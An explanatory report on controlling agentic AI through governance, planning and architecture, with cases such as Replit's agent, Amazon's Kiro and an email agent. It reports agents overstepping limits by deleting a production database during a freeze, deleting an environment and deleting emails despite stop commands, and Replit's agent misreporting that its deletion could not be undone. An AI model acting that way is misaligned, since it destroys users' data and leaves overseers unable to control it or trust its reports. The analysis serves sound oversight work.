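# How governance, development planning and organisation help to control agentic AI systems

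## What organisations and system architecture each contribute to controlling an AI agent

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools such as program code, user accounts or payments. For example, an agent can buy printer paper, while a chatbot can only suggest which paper to buy. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies released agents at a sharply higher rate in 2025 and gave them more autonomy. The paper gathers the views of more than 100 contributors from AI companies, universities, government institutes and civil society. It defines an agent as a system that plans, adapts and acts "with little to no human oversight", which makes agents hard to control.

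Controlling an agent means monitoring what it does and intervening where needed, so that it stays within the bounds set by the people responsible for it. Technology contributes by limiting what the agent can access or do. The organisation that builds or uses the agent must choose those limits and answer for them. How much the technical and organisational parts depend on each other varies between controls.

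### One agent and its spending limit

A company of 200 people might use an agent to keep its offices supplied. The agent reads stock levels, compares sellers, places orders and pays from a company account, deciding for itself which seller to pick and in what order to work. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a legal study from Queen Mary University of London with funding from Microsoft, describes this as a split between two kinds of autonomy, with the company choosing the goal and the agent choosing the means. The agent can also call on other AI systems, so the company cannot list in advance everything the agent might do.

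The company does not want any single order to cost more than £500. It could write that limit into the agent's instructions, but the limit would then depend on the model (the trained program that produces the agent's decisions) following the instructions every time. It could instead set the payment service to reject any order above £500. This is an architectural control, meaning that it is part of the system around the model and holds whatever the model outputs. Other architectural controls include restricted permissions, logging, stop mechanisms and sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments meant to keep an agent from reaching outside systems.

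The governance process is the set of rules by which the company approves, oversees, records and stops the agent's work, including the rule on who may raise the £500. Development planning covers what people decide before they build, test or release the agent, including its purpose, limits, tests, staff and the conditions for moving on. The organisation is the people who carry this out, with their roles, skills, incentives and reporting lines. Often there are two organisations, a provider that develops the AI system and a deployer that uses it. Here the deployer is the company that needs the paper.

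A careful team might first try the agent in an isolated environment with a dummy account. Before the agent handles real money, it has to pass a stage gate, a review required before it moves to a phase with more access. For a riskier agent, the reviewers might ask for a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the system is acceptably safe for this use. The agent then goes to work in the production system, the live system that staff and suppliers depend on. Software or people monitor its orders and raise an alert while there is still time to intervene. Orders above £300 wait at a human checkpoint until a buyer approves them. If the buyer sees something odd that she cannot settle, she escalates it, passing it to someone inside or outside the company with the authority to act.

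### What the organisation does for the limit

A control that rejects an agent's payments above a limit depends on people to set the limit, build and pay for the control, keep it switched on, respond to its alerts, and check that it works.

It is hard to set the right limits for a purchasing agent. A spending cap of £500 suits a company that buys paper and toner but is too low for one that buys laptops. Someone also has to decide whether the cap applies to an order or to a month, and which sellers are acceptable. The provider cannot make these decisions because it does not know what the company buys, and the company may know little about how the model tends to fail. Reed and colleagues treat this as a general problem of AI supply chains, where neither side has both the knowledge and the control, and they expect commercial confidentiality to make the problem persist.

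Someone then has to pay an engineer to build the check. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts which problems in AI security mattered most, and frameworks for managing agents' permissions came third. They add that even where a fix exists, cost and a lack of organisational capacity can delay or prevent its adoption. Several of these authors disclose that they work for firms that sell AI security services, so their ranking deserves somewhat less weight. But Bengio and colleagues, a much larger group, similarly write in the Singapore Consensus that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that market incentives alone did not get companies to use them.

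A control also has to remain effective when people find it inconvenient. Suppose the workshop urgently needs a £4,000 pump one Friday, and a manager raises the payment cap to £5,000 to get the order through. If nobody lowers it on Monday, the company's handbook will still give a limit of £500 while the payment service allows £5,000. This failure can happen even if the agent behaves normally. An ordinary rule about who may change the setting, and for how long, prevents it.

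Someone in the organisation has to read and act on the alerts a system raises. If an agent attempts forty orders of £900 overnight and the payment service rejects every one, the cause of the attempts still remains, and the alert may have gone to someone who has left the company. Reed and colleagues argue that people who oversee agents need logs, test results and documentation while the system is running, along with clear escalation routes and possibly the authority to suspend it. Bengio and colleagues argue that when a developer finds worrying behaviour in its own system, the danger depends largely on whether its staff escalate the finding or play it down in favour of other priorities. Human approval also fails as a check if a buyer approves every order without reading it. Reed and colleagues leave it to the employer to prevent this through training and procedures.

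Checking is probably the easiest of the five tasks to skip, because a broken limit and a working one look the same until something tests them. For the purchasing agent the check is cheap: place an order for £501 once a month and see whether it fails. Yet Bengio and colleagues find that audits of organisational safety are uncommon in AI. Reed and colleagues offer one reason why a firm might not want to look. Thorough monitoring produces evidence that a regulator can use against the firm, whereas minimal monitoring leaves room to plead ignorance. (Singapore's government covers similar ground in its own framework for agentic AI, under four dimensions.)

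### What the architecture does for governance

Now suppose the company has rules but no technical limit. The handbook forbids orders above £500, and a buyer reviews the agent's purchases every Friday. The buyer sees an order that breaks the rule only after the agent has spent the money, whereas the payment service could refuse it at the time of purchase.

Reed and colleagues start from regulators' view that governing a technology has four stages: identifying the risks, putting safeguards in place, monitoring for failure, and improving. They argue that every stage requires knowing how the system is likely to act and why. This is hard to know for agents, because they choose their own means and their behaviour may drift as they accumulate interactions. A company can therefore complete all four stages and produce documents that satisfy an inspector without controlling the agent. Reed and colleagues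 conclude that policies for reviewing an agent's decisions cannot be enough. The company must also restrict the agent's scope by technical means, so that it cannot make decisions beyond what the company expected.

The argument for a cap is stronger than the legal support cited for it, which is two data-protection cases, one over Snap's chatbot and one over the profiling of employees at the retailer H&M. Neither involved an agent that spends money or changes other people's systems. The argument is persuasive because a company can rule out every order above £500 without predicting which odd order the agent might place.

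Architecture also supplies records. An agent built on a language model will explain its reasoning if asked, but Reed and colleagues warn that the explanation need not be true. A log in the payment service of what the agent ordered, when and from whom does not depend on the agent's account, and the Friday reviewer would have little to check without it.

System architecture also provides a way to stop the agent. A manager may have full authority to halt it, but she needs a means of doing so that does not depend on the agent, such as a switch that cancels its payment credentials.

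None of this replaces judgement. A £480 order placed with a fraudulent seller is under the cap, so only a person or a further control will catch it.

### Planning before the agent exists

The Singapore Consensus defines control as monitoring and intervention after people have created a system, but its companion report on managing the risks of agents places some safeguards earlier. That report groups ten principles by phase of work, with three under design and development: least privilege (an agent gets only the access its task needs), traceable identity (people can tell which agent did what) and auditability (people can reconstruct an agent's actions afterwards). The grouping implies that people must decide what an agent may access before they test or release it.

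If the team lets the purchasing agent log in through the purchasing manager's account, even a complete log won't show which orders she placed and which the agent placed. Giving the agent its own identity takes little work at the start, but doing it after a year of orders means reworking the accounts, the permissions and probably the contracts with suppliers.

Planning depends on foreseeing what an agent will do, which is difficult. Reed and colleagues call the design of safeguards against unknown risks "largely a matter of informed guesswork". The Consensus does not rely on planning alone, since four of its ten principles (runtime assurance, interruptibility, legibility and human oversight) apply while the agent is at work. Bengio and colleagues conclude that technical solutions will be far from sufficient without policy.

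The Consensus warns about organisations that neglect methods they already have, while the legal study warns about organisations that rely on reviewing decisions after the event. Both would support having someone choose the £500 cap before release and having the payment service enforce it. Gekker and colleagues combine both requirements when they say agents' permissions should be "granular and governable by policy".

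### Two readings of "precondition"

People often call good governance a precondition for controlling agents. Strictly, this means that a control cannot work unless the organisation takes some step. More loosely, it means that the control can work without that step, but works better or for longer with it.

The same step can be a strict precondition for one control and a loose one for another. Staff who answer alerts are a strict precondition for the alert, which does nothing if nobody reads it, but not for the cap, because the payment service rejects a £900 order even when nobody is awake. Choosing a figure is a strict precondition for the cap, because there is no cap without one. The monthly test order is a loose precondition, since the cap would work without it until the cap developed a fault.

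The claim that a technical control depends on an organisational step is informative only if it is clear which organisation must take which step, and whether the step comes before the agent runs or continues while it runs. Suppose the provider ships the agent with a default cap of £200 and the deployer never opens the settings. The cap holds even though the deployer has decided nothing. Somebody at the provider did choose the cap, but if that counts, then every control has an organisational precondition simply because people made it, and the claim is true but uninformative.

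To support the strict reading, one also needs a reason to think that the control would have failed without the missing step, whatever else the company had done. A case in which a badly run company's agent caused harm is not enough to prove it.

### The test car in Tempe

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, allows this kind of analysis in unusual detail. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Uber's experimental automated driving system was controlling the car, a modified Volvo, and one employee, the operator, was behind the wheel.

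The crash predates today's agents, and the car was not an agent in the current sense. It drove a route that Uber had mapped beforehand, and the Singapore Consensus excludes self-driving cars from its scope because they are narrow systems. The case is useful here because of the quality of the inquiry. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US federal agency, had the car's data, the video from inside it and the company's records, and it examined the machine and the organisation together. The agency's purpose is to find causes, and it does not assign blame.

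According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the label changed, the system discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict her path. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers, worried about false alarms, had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking. They had also programmed the system not to brake hard if hard braking could no longer prevent the collision. The car sounded an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact and hit her at 39 mph.

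The car already had a second safeguard, Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber had arranged for both to switch off whenever its own system drove, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo ran this test itself and assumed ideal sensors.

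With those systems off, the operator was the main safeguard. Until the autumn of 2017 Uber had put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to log events. It then cut the crew to one, on the grounds that a new tablet had made logging simpler. This let it run more cars. The operator on the night had driven the route in automated mode 73 times. Records show that her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. For about a third of the time the car was moving, she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console.

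Uber prohibited operators from using phones and had a camera pointed at them, but it lacked people to enforce the policy and review the video. Managers seldom watched the video, usually only after someone had reported a possible breach. They still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, which should have suggested that there were more. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed this operator's video. Uber's self-driving group had over 1,000 staff but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose sole job was to assess the risk of road tests. It began to set up a safety management system, an organisation-wide procedure for managing risk and checking that the safeguards work, only after the crash.

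The board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her. Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency (the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works). The board attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, put more weight on the company's role. He called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that did not put safety first (Insurance Journal, 2019).

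Uber stopped road tests the next day and resumed them nine months later with these changes.

| Safeguard | At the time of the crash | From December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo's warning and braking | Off during automated driving | On at all times; Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo to rank the braking commands |
| Uber's own emergency braking | One-second pause; no hard braking if a crash was unavoidable | No pause; hard braking even if it can only soften the impact |
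| People in the car | One | Two |
| Checks on the operator | Video that managers rarely viewed | Camera that sounds a chime and sends a report to the supervisor |
| Safety staff | Head of operations doubled as safety manager | Separate safety department, independent of development and testing |
| Test conditions | Up to 45 mph | One-mile loop, up to 25 mph |

The top row matters most for the argument about preconditions. The two braking systems did conflict, but engineers resolved the problem within nine months once the company wanted it resolved. The last row is a reason for caution, because the new arrangements operated under easier conditions, at 25 mph on a short loop.

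After any agent failure, we can ask what the organisation had decided or left undecided, which technical control relied on that decision, and whether the control could have held anyway. In Tempe, the company had decided to switch off Volvo's braking, and the strict reading applies because a control that is off cannot stop a car. Left on, the braking might well have worked despite a distracted operator and a company without a safety department, if Volvo's simulation is roughly right. The operator's watchfulness is a less clear case. The NTSB judged that one attentive person would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen it, so a second operator and regular video checks were not strictly necessary. But they would have made it much less likely that the car depended on one person who was watching television instead of the road.

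## Coding agents with access to live systems: Replit in 2025 and Amazon in 2025–26

Software failures seldom get an inquiry like the one in Tempe. For coding agents, which write, run and change software, the public record is mostly posts by the person who lost data, statements from the company that made the tool, and press reports. These sources are enough to compare two cases, at the software company Replit and at Amazon, in which an agent was able to change a production system.

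### Replit and the deleted database

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software businesses. In July 2025 he was building an app for it on Replit, a service that builds software from plain-language requests. SaaStr reports more than 100 hours of work on the app over nine days. The app was a demonstration, as heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reported, but it contained real records.

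On 18 July Lemkin posted that Replit's agent had deleted the database. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles, and Fortune (2025) gave the same figures, rounded. The agent's output described the loss as "months of work", which cannot be right for a nine-day project.

The agent had clear instructions. According to heise online, the rules in a project file were to make no changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first. Lemkin had also declared a freeze, a period in which nobody may change the code or the live system. SaaStr reports that he repeated the freeze in eleven warnings in capital letters. That detail is less certain, because The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) mentions the eleven warnings in connection with a different fault, the agent's creation of a database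 of 4,000 fictional people.

The agent was also technically able to do what the file forbade. At the time, Replit gave each app a single database for previews, testing and live data, and the agent had direct access to it. A command the agent ran while building the app therefore acted on the real records. SaaStr's team had assumed that test and live data were in separate databases.

It is less certain why the agent ran that command. According to its output, the database had appeared empty, and the agent had "panicked" and then pushed a change without permission. Reed and colleagues' warning about agents' explanations applies here, and the order of events is odd, since a database that already looked empty may have lost its contents earlier. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data while working in development. He called this "Unacceptable"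 and wrote that it "should never be possible".

The agent's output also stated that nobody could restore the data. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and on 19 July he reported that it had worked.

Masad promised to separate development from production automatically, with one database for building and testing and another for the app that customers use. Replit had begun this work before the deletion. Plushcap's summary of an earlier Replit post on security lists the separation among the features Replit was introducing, and Masad described a rollout that had begun. Some users had built the same arrangement by hand with an outside database. The separation was in a test phase in late July, and Replit (2025) announced in December that its new database had become the default for new apps. Replit planned to shut down the older shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after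 Lemkin's was deleted.

According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent can change the development database freely. It can read the production database through a read-only copy but cannot change it. Changes to the data's structure reach production only when the app's owner publishes a new version. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the owner try them on a copy, and applies them after the owner approves. It has also added a planning mode, in which the agent discusses work without carrying it out. SaaStr welcomed the separation of the development and production databases but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze.

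### Amazon and its coding agent Kiro

Amazon is a far larger organisation than Replit and had rules for this kind of work. Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud computing business, use Kiro, a coding agent that AWS makes. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro had caused an interruption in mid-December. Briefly's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* attributes the story to four people familiar with the matter. They said that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption. The Financial Times also reported at least one other outage involving Amazon's AI tools.

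Amazon replied publicly that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that someone had given too much access to a role, which is a set of permissions for a user or program. According to Amazon, the interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 geographic regions, and no customers contacted the company about it. Amazon also said it was entirely false that a second event had affected AWS.

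Despite the tone of the exchange, the two accounts agree that there was an interruption in December, that an AI tool was involved, and that access was broader than intended. In its post, Amazon did not dispute the 13 hours or say what Kiro had deleted. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* connects the two accounts by reporting that Kiro normally needs two people to approve a change before pushing it, but in this case had the permissions of the engineer operating it, which were too broad.

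The second outage remains disputed. Particle.news' *Amazon Says Access-Control Failures, Not AI Autonomy, Behind AWS AI-Linked Outages*, a digest of the early coverage, reports that Amazon attributed both incidents to user error, which is hard to reconcile with the flat denial that came later. Perhaps the second incident affected something outside AWS. The newspaper's sources are anonymous and Amazon sells Kiro, so neither side's account is enough to settle the question without an incident log.

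Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access. In March the Financial Times linked several outages of Amazon's shopping site to AI-written code. Amazon denied that link, and also denied reports that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. It said that one of the incidents did involve an AI tool, when an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon conceded that its systems had let the mistake spread further than they should have. Tighter permissions for the AI tool would not have helped, because a person carried out the advice, but a tighter limit on what one engineer could change might have.

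Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, reads Amazon's two replies as a shift from "informing" to "coping". That may be fair about their tone, but Amazon's argument should still be judged on its merits.

### Technical fault, planning fault or user error

Amazon is right in a narrow sense. Somebody gave a role too much access, and the access system worked as configured. Amazon adds that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. This is true of the permission, since an engineer with that role could also have deleted the environment.

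The agent may still have made a difference. An engineer repairing a live service would rarely delete it and start again, and an ordinary script does only what its author wrote. An agent chooses its own means, so it may use access that nobody had used for years. If so, the same careless setting does more harm when an agent works under it, though one incident can't show how much more. Amazon's argument is therefore a stronger case for setting access carefully than for excusing the agent.

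"User error" also fits badly with Amazon's own remedy. If the only problem had been one person's mistake, Amazon could have corrected the role and trained the person. It changed the rule for everyone who needs production access, which suggests that an engineer could previously get such access without a second person checking it. Whether or not anyone had chosen that arrangement, it was in place before Kiro started work, which makes it a planning fault. It was also a planning fault to let the agent work under its operator's permissions instead of an identity of its own.

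The label of user error is even weaker for Replit. The platform did not offer database separation, so Lemkin could not have switched it on, and an outside database would have helped only if he had known he needed one. SaaStr asks whether the mistake was partly its own. But Replit knew how its databases worked, had judged separation worth building, and released an agent with write access before the separation was ready. The technical fault resulted from a decision about the order of development.

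Replit's decision was necessary for control, because even a careful customer could not make the platform enforce a boundary it lacked. Amazon's decision was less essential, because the two-person sign-off already existed and a correctly set role would have kept it in force without further review. Peer review makes it more likely that someone notices a wrong setting, but a hurried colleague can still approve one.

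### Why the written rule did not hold

As with the purchasing agent's £500 limit, an instruction works only if the model follows it, whereas a permission is a setting in another system, here a database server. Replit's agent had been told not to make unapproved changes, but its account had permission to make them. Once the model issued the command, only the account's permissions determined whether the server would run it.

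Changing the model can also change how reliably an agent follows an instruction, even if nobody edits the instruction. According to heise online, Lemkin had apparently switched from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4 for reasons of cost and performance, though nobody has shown that this contributed to the deletion. A server that blocks deletions will block them whichever model the agent uses.

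In both failures, no permission setting then stopped the agent. A conventional software team enforces a freeze by locking its release system, so an engineer who forgets the freeze and tries to change something gets an error message. Lemkin could only tell the agent not to make changes. On 20 July he complained that there was no way to enforce a freeze on a service like Replit, and The Register reported his account that the agent broke the freeze again seconds later. Amazon had permissions that enforced its sign-off rule, but they did not cover the role that Kiro was using.

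A case from February 2026 followed the same course, but with no organisation behind the agent. Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta (work on making AI systems do what people intend), connected an agent called OpenClaw to her own email. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that she had tried it on a small "toy" inbox and had told it to confirm before acting. Her real inbox was much larger. When a task involves more text than a model can take in at once, the software compresses the older part, and Yue's explanation was that this had removed her instruction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had also deleted the instructions to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files. The agent deleted or archived over 200 emails while she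 sent stop commands from her phone, according to TechRadar's *Enterprise AI governance cannot live in a prompt*, an opinion piece by an employee of a firm that sells agent software to businesses. A speaker at a technology conference later said that it had deleted her entire inbox, which the count of 200 does not support. Yue had to run to her computer to stop the agent, and she called the episode a "rookie mistake". She had chosen the tool, the test and the access by herself, with no colleague to ask why an agent that was supposed to wait for approval could delete anything.

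These mistakes were serious because the agent could not undo them. If an agent writes a bad line of code, someone can restore the previous line. But a deleted record can be recovered only if a copy exists elsewhere, which depends on what people arranged before the deletion.

Replit had a way to restore deleted data. *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025), written for the database supplier Neon, described the feature when it launched in May, two months before the deletion. Each checkpoint saved the state of the data as well as the code, and Neon typically kept up to seven days of history. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide already stated that a rollback would reverse database changes. The agent wrongly said otherwise, and Masad explained that it had not had access to the right internal documents, as TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reported.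 If Lemkin had accepted the agent's statement and come back two weeks later, the history would probably have been gone. He told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim.

According to Replit's *Data recovery*, customers on the cheaper Core plan can restore a production database to any moment in the past seven days, and those on the Pro and Teams plans to any moment in the past 28. Restoring the data does not restore the code, so the owner has to return both to the same moment. A company whose staff check the records once a month may discover an error after its plan's recovery period has passed.

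### A permission plan for a database agent

Suppose the 200-person company with the purchasing agent also wants an agent to maintain the database of suppliers, prices and past orders behind its ordering app. The plan below gives the agent more freedom where mistakes would do less harm. The database administrator is the person who runs the company's databases.

| What the agent may do | Who decides | Who enforces it, and how | Monthly check |
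|---|---|---|---|
| Read live data | Purchasing manager, who chooses the tables and leaves out suppliers' bank details | Database administrator gives the agent its own account on a read-only copy | Try to change a record from that account; the server should refuse |
| Write to a development copy | Head of engineering | Administrator keeps the copy on a separate server; the agent has no password for the live one | Try the agent's password on the live server; it should fail |
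| Change production with approval | Head of engineering names the approvers; one of them, who did not request the change, decides each case | Release service applies a change only if it finds a recorded approval | Submit a harmless change without approval; the service should reject it |
| Never delete live data | Managing director, on the purchasing manager's advice | Administrator withholds the right to delete from the agent's account and from the release service | Try to delete a dummy record from each account; the server should refuse both times |

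In the first two rows, the server enforces the limits on the agent's access. The agent can delete everything in the development copy, but at worst the administrator has to make a new one. Replit eventually set roughly the same limits. These limits also let the company change models without reconsidering access.

The third row depends on a person reading the change before approving it. Someone who approves forty changes a day will read them less well, and studies of coding teams have begun to measure this limit. It is sensible to save approvals for changes that could do lasting harm, as official guidance such as Singapore's also suggests. The approver needs to see what the change did to a copy of the live data, including how many records it altered, because a line of database code that alters one record can look much like one that alters them all.

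The ban on deletion in the fourth row does not prevent all data loss. Even if the server refuses delete commands, an update that sets every price to zero destroys the prices. Renaming a column can also destroy data. Replit warns users that they lose the data in a renamed column if they don't confirm the renaming when they publish. So the company still needs the approval step, and it needs backups for whatever the approver misses. When the company has to delete something, such as a supplier's records at the supplier's request, the administrator does it by hand from her own account.

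The plan also needs a rule for emergencies, when people are most tempted to widen access. According to Particle.news' summary of the Financial Times report, Kiro was fixing a live problem when it deleted the environment. In this company, the head of engineering may let the agent work on the live server during an outage, but only if a second person agrees and the agent uses a temporary account that expires after two hours. The ban on deletion still applies, so the agent must propose any plan to rebuild the database from scratch to a person.

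Recovery is the administrator's job. She keeps daily backups for 60 days, because the purchasing manager reconciles the orders monthly and might not notice a loss until the next reconciliation. Neither the agent nor the release service has access to the backups. Once a quarter, the administrator restores one to a spare server and checks the number of orders against the accounts.

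## Human review of work produced by coding agents: three studies

Under the permission plan for the database agent, a person reads each change before it reaches the live system. That is manageable if the agent proposes five changes a day, but coding agents can propose far more, while the number of people able to judge those changes grows slowly. Managers therefore have to plan for review capacity, meaning how many changes their organisation's people can properly check in a given time.

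Software teams already have a routine for this kind of approval. A developer submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to the shared code. A colleague reads it, may comment on it, and approves it before someone merges it. When an agent writes the change, the colleague's review is the human checkpoint.

### A company that ordered twice the output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies this routine at an unnamed mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told several hundred engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, but took no part in the analysis.

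Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. These averages cover the 564 developers who were active in at least three months. AI probably accounts for only part of the rise. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI tools, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, and their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start and how heavily to use the tools. Developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

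The number of pull requests at the company rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose 1.5-fold. AI review software filled much of the gap, reviewing 84% of pull requests, up from about 19%. The share that people reviewed at all fell from 89% to 68%, and the share they commented on fell from about 39% to 21%.

Those percentages hide the growth in volume. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the company handled about 310 in April 2026. Applying the rounded shares to those totals gives roughly this picture:

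| What people did with the pull requests | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, which is close to the growth in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. It looks as if each person does a fixed amount of careful review, and the additional work goes through with a silent approval or no human review. A silent approval can follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong, so the 146 were not necessarily all unread. But reviewers were approving twice as many pull requests, and the pull requests were longer.

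Waiting times were also a sign of strain. At the peak in 2025, one pull request in ten took more than about 66 hours from the first saved work to the merge. That figure fell in early 2026, but pull requests that received a written human comment still took longer than they had before volume took off. For these, the equivalent figure rose from about 63 hours to a peak near 114, and was still around 73 in 2026. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by routing work around human review.

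This was one company, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and an unusually strong push to use them. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations with AI projects, reports that people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests people wrote with AI in open-source projects closed without any explicit review. At the company He and colleagues studied, a developer's AI-written pull requests were about as likely to get a human review as the same developer's other work in the same month. Review declined there for all code, which suggests that the volume of code caused the decline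 more than any special trust in AI.

### What steady merge and revert rates can show

The company's merge rate fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change also fell a little. A manager might conclude that people had been reviewing more than necessary.

The merge rate is weak evidence for that conclusion. It measures how often reviewers and software accept changes, so it stays high even if they accept changes without reading them. Reverts are better evidence because they come after the merge. If unread changes had broken the product straight away, developers would have had to undo more of them. He and colleagues therefore treat the figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they cannot rule out harm to quality.

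A revert happens only if somebody notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of writing a fix. By April 2026, developers' use of AI was associated with 2.6 times as many bug fixes, but only 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The data do not show whether those fixes addressed old faults or new ones. To check this partly, the researchers looked at what developers did in the week after merging a pull request. After merging an AI-written one, they were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they may have been busier. The check covers only the same developer's work over one or two weeks.

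Problems that take longer to emerge would not appear in any of these figures. An over-broad permission like the one at Amazon can remain in a system for months before an agent uses it. Code that is hard to understand becomes a problem only when someone needs to change it. Reverting code also does not restore deleted data.

The revert rate may have stayed steady because the AI reviewers caught what people used to catch, or because people's reviews had never prevented many reverts. To investigate, the company could have engineers read a random sample of merged changes that no person had reviewed. If they read 50 and found no serious faults, the true share of such changes with serious faults would probably be below 6%. That would be useful to know for ordinary features, but it would not be reassuring for changes to payments.

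### From written code to released software

Review is one of several steps between writing code and releasing a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured output at each step for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, because developers in the same year might have been using AI without leaving a public trace. The table gives their estimates for all generations of tools combined, 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

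| Measure of output | Multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests opened | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. The commit figure includes agents that work on their own for long periods, but the release figure leaves them out because they cannot release software. Without them, commits still rose by about 140%, so most of the gap remains. The release estimate is also less consistent across tools. It is about 29% for users of Anthropic's Claude Code, but statistically indistinguishable from zero for users of GitHub's agents and for users of OpenAI's.

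Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by "weak links", the idea that the slowest necessary step limits the whole chain. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If that output grows by a factor *A* while human effort stays the same, then with the values that best fit their data the next stage grows by a factor of

[0.75 × *A*⁻³ + 0.25]^(−1/3)

Autocomplete tools, which suggest code as the developer types, raised the number of lines by a factor of 3.28. For that increase, the formula predicts about 1.5 times as many files, which matches the measured 1.51. However large *A* becomes, the formula never predicts more than about 1.59 times as many files, unless AI also does some of the work at that stage. Agents do some of it, and they raised the number of files by more than the formula predicts from code alone.

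The study describes this calculation as suggestive, since it fits a simple model to a handful of averages. It counts the pull requests that developers open but does not measure the time people spend reviewing them. Review may account for much of the difference, but so may testing, polishing and deciding what to release. Some of the extra code was probably wordier than a person would have written, and some may have been experiments that nobody meant to release. The sample covers only public projects, and the study measures quality only indirectly. On Apple's App Store, new apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not grow.

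The gap between commits and releases therefore suggests that the human stages of software production limit how much of the extra code reaches users, not that people were filtering out bad work. At He and colleagues' company, managers loosened that limit by letting more work through without human review.

In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood reports that Demirer recommends making teams smaller and moving the people this frees to merging, releasing and maintaining software. A company that shrinks its teams without moving anyone to these later stages will have fewer people to check more code.

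### Turning failures into rules

Davis, Amusuo and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Code, Costly Judgment*, describe a 12-week project with almost no human code review. One of them, a software engineering professor, had Anthropic's Claude build a system that makes slides and documents accessible to people with disabilities. The system grew to 420,000 lines of code, almost none of which he read. He kept 88 field notes, which the team compared with the project's record of 18,662 commits.

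He studied the code's failures instead of reading the code. He asked whether each failure was a one-off or a sign that the project lacked a rule. If a rule was missing, he built it into the project, so that every later agent had to work within it. Davis and colleagues call this governance conversion, because it turns an observed failure into a lasting constraint. Most existing approaches derive limits from known obligations, such as a regulation, before an agent starts. Davis and colleagues argue that many necessary limits become apparent only after agents have made plausible mistakes.

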